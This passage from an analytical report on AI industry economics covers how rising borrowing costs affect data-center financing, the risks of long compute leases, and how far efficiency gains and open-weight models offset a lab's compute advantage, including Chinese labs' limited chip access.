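Interest at that level would make a new site uneconomic. Borrowing the full $38 billion cost of a gigawatt site at 15% instead of 6% would add $3.4 billion to the $8.5 billion a year it normally costs to own and run. CoreWeave doesn't pay the higher yield on bonds it has already sold, but it would have to offer something similar to sell new ones.

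Investors also became less willing to buy shares in AI companies. Chip and neocloud stocks fell when the Financial Times published the lower figure for OpenAI's revenue. The Australian data center company Firmus canceled its stock market listing, and AirTrunk postponed listing a property trust in Singapore. Bankers had suggested valuing Anthropic at $2 trillion, but by October some investors thought $1.4–1.5 trillion was more realistic.

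Lenders were still lending, though. In the same weeks, Lambda borrowed $1 billion against its chips with an investment-grade credit rating of Baa1. Patience thinks the difference was whether a reliable customer had agreed to pay, and considers this a healthy sign. That explains Lambda and Firmus better than it explains CoreWeave, which mostly has contracts with the largest technology companies.

### Whether the money is running out

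Epoch AI argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs' growth. Its best evidence is that Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, and that investors put together much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Some even lent without Broadcom's protection. Broadcom and two investment firms now want to finance more than 20 gigawatts the same way by 2028.

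Ed Zitron, a longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks the money is already running out. He points to OpenAI, which set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A month later it had raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, after several large investors showed little interest. Zitron notes that the $11 billion wouldn't pay for even three months of OpenAI's computing. He expects the boom to end when data center loans and venture capital become hard to get.

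His own figures suggest that OpenAI isn't close to that point. It had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, then received $35 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank. With the new $11 billion, that comes to almost $150 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since March. That would pay for about three years of compute at the 2026 rate, even without revenue. But OpenAI's costs have been tripling every year, so it would need much more money if its sales didn't catch up.

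Anthropic's share sale came two weeks after Zitron's article and is strong evidence against his wider claim. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares rose on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows. Investors put a record sum into the lab with the fastest-growing revenue even while they avoided other AI companies.

Epoch AI's evidence is also incomplete, because it comes from one successful lab and predates the October scare. The Information's article on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda named capital as the main bottleneck, ahead of compute. These companies borrow to buy chips, so they notice high interest rates sooner than a lab that only pays rent. Anthropic may still feel the effects later if its smaller suppliers can't borrow enough to build what they promised.

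So far, expensive credit has widened the gap between strong and weak borrowers. This helps the leading labs and the largest cloud companies and makes it harder for a new competitor to catch up.

### When a long contract becomes a burden

Long contracts are valuable during a shortage, as Anthropic's cheap TPU lease shows, but in a glut, labs that had waited would have the advantage.

Suppose two labs each use 5 gigawatts. One has long contracts at $13 million per megawatt a year, within Patel's range, and pays $65 billion annually. If rents fall by half, the other lab, which rents for short periods, pays $32.5 billion and can cut its prices. The first lab would probably match those prices, because it owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips. It might then keep most of its customers but earn too little to pay its suppliers.

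Better chips could cause such a fall in rents even if demand kept growing. A lab with a five-year lease would have to keep paying for old chips while its rivals rented new ones that served several times as many agents per megawatt.

Anthropic has enough money to survive a long period without growth. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale brought that to about $228 billion. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's rate and other cash costs stayed at roughly $19 billion a year, it could meet all the commitments in the table until late 2030. If revenue fell by half, the money would last until about mid-2029. Canceling the SpaceX lease and other flexible deals would make the money last longer.

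Revenue could fall sharply, because most customers can leave at short notice. Two customers brought in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Patience.

If a lab defaulted, it would probably do so when demand for its chips was low. In the TPU deal, if Anthropic stopped paying with all $34.5 billion outstanding, and the racks sold for 40% of that, the sale would raise about $14 billion. All of it would go to the lenders with Broadcom's guarantee, and Broadcom would owe them another $16 billion. The other lenders would get nothing from the sale. A competitor could buy the working racks for less than half of what Anthropic had agreed to pay.

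## How far efficiency makes up for smaller clusters

A lab that can't pay for more chips can try to do more with the ones it has. If AI methods improve fast enough, a larger fleet of chips gives a lab only a short head start, because a smaller fleet can soon do the same work. This is the main technical argument against a compute moat, and people most often cite falling prices as evidence for it.

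### The price of a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score over time. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

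How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how new the level of performance is. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the fall at 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from a drop in the computing a task needs.

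Prices fell much more slowly by a broader measure. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with their benchmark scores and found that the price of a given quality fell by about 52% a year, or 2.1-fold. Epoch AI's 13-fold decline follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so only customers who keep switching models get it. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's estimate is also fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it by about two thirds.

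These rates give a rough idea of how long a lab with a fixed number of chips needs to match what a larger fleet can do today:

years to match = ln(size of the larger fleet ÷ size of the smaller) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

| Yearly fall in cost | Larger fleet is 3 times the size | Larger fleet is 10 times the size |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman's average) | 5 months | 11 months |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, after two years) | 9 months | 18 months |
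| 2.1-fold (Zhu) | 18 months | 38 months |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet was about three times the size of SpaceXAI's, so the first column of results reflects a realistic gap between two leading labs. The true delays are probably longer, because part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips, which help a lab only if it buys them.

### Training a model with less compute

Training has become more efficient too. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the organization's capability index in January 2026 after a training run of 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5, well inside the margin of error, with about an eleventh of the compute. Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

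DeepSeek's models show what better methods can do when compute hardly changes. Its May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 142. V3.2, released in December, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ and scored 146.5, a rate of more than eight points a year from methods and data alone. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the best models gain 14 points a year, while the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year. On these figures, better methods could account for more than half of the progress at the frontier. However, the uncertainty ranges for the two DeepSeek scores overlap, and two models are a small sample.

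Such comparisons are hard to turn into a yearly rate because a few wasteful models can distort the result. In one informal analysis, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell by a median of 16-fold a year and an average of 44-fold. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations and scored 147 in July 2025. Sixteen days later, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 146 with about a hundredth of the compute. Most of that difference reflects how the two companies trained their models, since methods didn't improve a hundredfold in two weeks.

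Some of the followers' efficiency also depends on the leaders. A lab can train its model on answers from another lab's stronger model, and so skip some of the research that the other lab had to pay for.

### Where the savings come from

Sparse models save the most arithmetic. Quilici and colleagues describe DeepSeek V4 Pro as using about 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, or 3%. A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for each token, would need about 33 times as much arithmetic, apart from attention. This ratio overstates the benefit, because a lab building a dense model would make it smaller. Sparse models don't save memory, since the chips still have to hold every parameter.

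Long agent sessions gain more from cheaper attention. Linear attention goes further than the cache compression that Kimi uses, because it replaces the stored keys and values with a summary that stays the same size however long the text gets. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses a version called GatedDeltaNet in some of its layers. If Kimi K2.6 used it in half of its layers, the time spent on arithmetic for a fresh 128,000-token request would fall from 91 milliseconds to little more than 50, and the cache would shrink by almost half. Good caching would reduce the saving in arithmetic but not the saving in memory.

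Lower precision means storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits. Using four bits instead of eight halves the memory that the parameters take up and doubles the peak speed of a GB200. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits on an eight-chip B200 server at four bits but wouldn't at eight. Quilici and colleagues measured 12 times the performance per dollar on Qwen3.5 when they compared a B300 using four-bit numbers with an H100, though some of that gain comes from the newer chip. Rounding can make a model less accurate, so engineers have to test how far they can lower the precision.

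Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding roughly triples decode output, but it works only where the software supports it. Until recently, the serving program vLLM couldn't combine it with one of the ways engineers split Kimi K3 across several B200 servers. As a result, AMD's MI355X easily beat the B200 on that model.

In distillation, a lab trains a small model to imitate a large one. Companies rarely publish how much this contributes, but small models have become surprisingly good. Epoch AI's data includes two Qwen 3.5 models from February 2026. The larger scored 146 on the index and uses 17 billion parameters per token. The smaller scored 145 and uses 3 billion, which means less than a fifth of the arithmetic per token.

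An agent can also send easy steps to a cheap model and only hard ones to an expensive model. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* lists Cursor, Vercel and Databricks among the companies that now offer such routing. It doesn't report a measured saving, but prices on the marketplace OpenRouter give a rough idea of the potential. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that a million tokens there cost an average of $0.52 from closed models and $0.084 from open ones in October. A customer that sent 70% of its tokens to open models would pay about $0.21 per million, 59% less than with closed models alone. The saving shrinks if the expensive model has to fix the cheap one's mistakes.

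The gains don't simply multiply. Speculative decoding does nothing for prefill, for example, and a small model has less left to save.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone with enough chips can run open-weight models, because their developers publish the parameters. Most of these developers have less compute than the leading closed labs, so their models are a good test of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, up from three in earlier years.

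*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate based on a different index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 64 days after a closed model first reached its score. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The estimate therefore depends almost as much on the date of measurement as on the model. Labs may also have had stronger unreleased models.

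The lag is longer for some skills. It is six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and about seven months on a visual test about assembling furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap moves in cycles, widening when a closed lab makes a breakthrough, such as reasoning or agents, and narrowing as others work out how to copy it. By their count, catching up has taken half as long in each era as in the one before, although there have been only three eras.

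Even seven months is short compared with the 1 to 3.6 years it takes to build a gigawatt site. If a lab gets ahead because it has more chips, open models will probably match its current model before it can finish another site of that size.

Compute alone doesn't explain the lag. The best American open-weight model on Raschka's list, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3, almost twice as far as Moonshot's model. Yet Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle and has far more compute than Moonshot.

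### Whether cheaper tokens free up chips

Efficiency would make large fleets less valuable if customers kept buying the same amount of AI, since serving them would take fewer chips. On OpenRouter, customers have bought far more. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026*, the platform handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that the average price of a million paid tokens fell from $0.88 to $0.14 between early January and late November. Paid use grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold.

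Lower prices caused only part of that growth. Agents also became much more capable during the year, and OpenRouter won new customers. The average price also fell faster than the price of a typical model. OpenRouter attributes 33% of the decline to caching, 28% to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, and 16% to a larger share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens.

The effect of cheaper tokens on spending has also weakened. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that the platform's price elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. At 1.2, a 1% price cut comes with about 1.2% more use, so spending hardly changes. In the latest four weeks, customers used 39% more tokens but spent about the same. Spending is a better guide than tokens to how many chips customers need, because cached tokens and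 small models take little computing. By this measure, efficiency kept up with demand on OpenRouter in those four weeks. Earlier in the year, demand had grown much faster than efficiency.

The same methods also help labs that already have the most chips. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because closed labs' models also keep getting cheaper at any given level of capability. His example, GPT-5.6 Luna, came from OpenAI, which had more compute than any other lab at the end of 2025. If two labs double the number of agents they can run per chip, the one with ten times as many chips can still run ten times as many agents. A small lab gains ground only if its methods are better than its rival's, or if customers already have all the agents they want.

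### What users of agents pay for

Accounts that behaved like agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. OpenRouter identifies these accounts by seven signals, including how often they call tools, so a person may be closely watching some of them. Requests from these accounts averaged 86,200 tokens in October, about 24 times the average for human users and close to the median of 88,000 in SemiAnalysis's benchmark.

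Zhang (2026), in *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户*, puts open-weight models at 78% of the platform's tokens but closed models at almost three quarters of spending. Nicolas calculates that closed models cost 4.3 times as much per token as open ones in January and 6.2 times as much in October.

These averages cover different work. Customers may save the closed models for hard tasks, and a task with more output costs more per token. Still, OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so customers who keep paying six times as much presumably think the closed model is worth it. Large companies often buy directly from the labs, and they favor closed models even more. Nicolas reports that Anthropic and OpenAI took 86% of corporate AI spending, up from 67% a year earlier.

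His explanation is that a lab doesn't have to keep one model ahead for long. Anthropic and OpenAI release a new model about every eight weeks, open models take about twice that long to catch up, and customers pay the premium for whichever model is newest. The labs have to renew this lead every few months, so it is hardly a moat in Buffett's sense. Compute still matters, because much of the work of renewing the lead is research that needs a lot of chips.

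Agents don't always need the newest model. They sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but accounted for 54% of spending, so their tokens cost about a third as much on average as everyone else's. Caching explains some of this difference, and their users probably also chose cheaper models for routine steps.

### Chinese labs and the chips they can get

Chinese labs are the hardest case to explain if compute decides the race. US export controls keep the best chips out of China, yet Chinese labs make the strongest open-weight models. Seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are in China, and their models account for 83% of the platform's open-weight tokens.

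The difference in hardware is very large. In November, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia was running the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of Colossus 2 at the time. They counted the site's cooling units in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips it probably held. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, and they expect Huawei's site to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

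Huawei can't close this gap quickly. By the end of March 2026 it had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, each 76% as fast as an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, less than half of Colossus 2's compute in late November. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has postponed selling the chips worldwide because it already can't meet demand in China.

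Chinese companies have made up for part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) cites an estimate from the South China Morning Post that these rentals gave them the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity at Horinger, and would give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

That forecast came before the United States restricted the practice. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major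 releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

These labs have enough compute for final training runs like those they have done so far. At 40% MFU with eight-bit numbers, Horinger could repeat the run behind Kimi K2.5 in about 25 hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 18 days. One as large as GPT-6 Astra's would take about 170 days, compared with 12 days on Colossus 2 at its August size. Huawei's chips may not reach 40% MFU, in which case all three runs would take longer at Horinger.

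Moonshot's forecast suggests that Chinese labs are short of compute mainly for research and reinforcement learning, since a lab that needs only days for a final training run wouldn't lose six months for lack of chips unless it also needed them for much else. DeepSeek, the lab best known for efficiency, is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips, according to Gerke in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, so it evidently doesn't expect efficiency to remove the need for large clusters.

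Chinese labs are probably short of chips for serving customers too, though the evidence is less direct. Serving customers takes chips away from research, and Huawei can't fill its orders. Stewart reports that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Low prices and weaker models could explain some of the gap, so it doesn't prove a shortage on its own.

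### Serving a model that someone else built

A shortage of chips at a Chinese lab doesn't keep people elsewhere from using its models, because other companies can serve agents with them. Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was about twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

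A company also needs far fewer chips to run the same number of agents if its model needs less compute. Stewart reports Epoch AI's estimate that all the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company running V4 Pro on a thirtieth of a leading lab's chips could run at least as many agents as the lab could on Fable 5. Its agents would be weaker, but customers might not mind for routine tasks that older models already do well.

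Such a business is unlikely to be very profitable, because any company with the same chips can offer the same model, and competition should push the price toward the cost of running it. Licenses can also be an obstacle. Epoch AI lists some open-weight models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, as restricted in how others may use them.

SpaceXAI could run one of Moonshot's Kimi models for millions of agents at Colossus 2 if the model's license allowed it. Moonshot, which trained the model, may soon be unable to rent enough Nvidia chips to serve that many agents itself.
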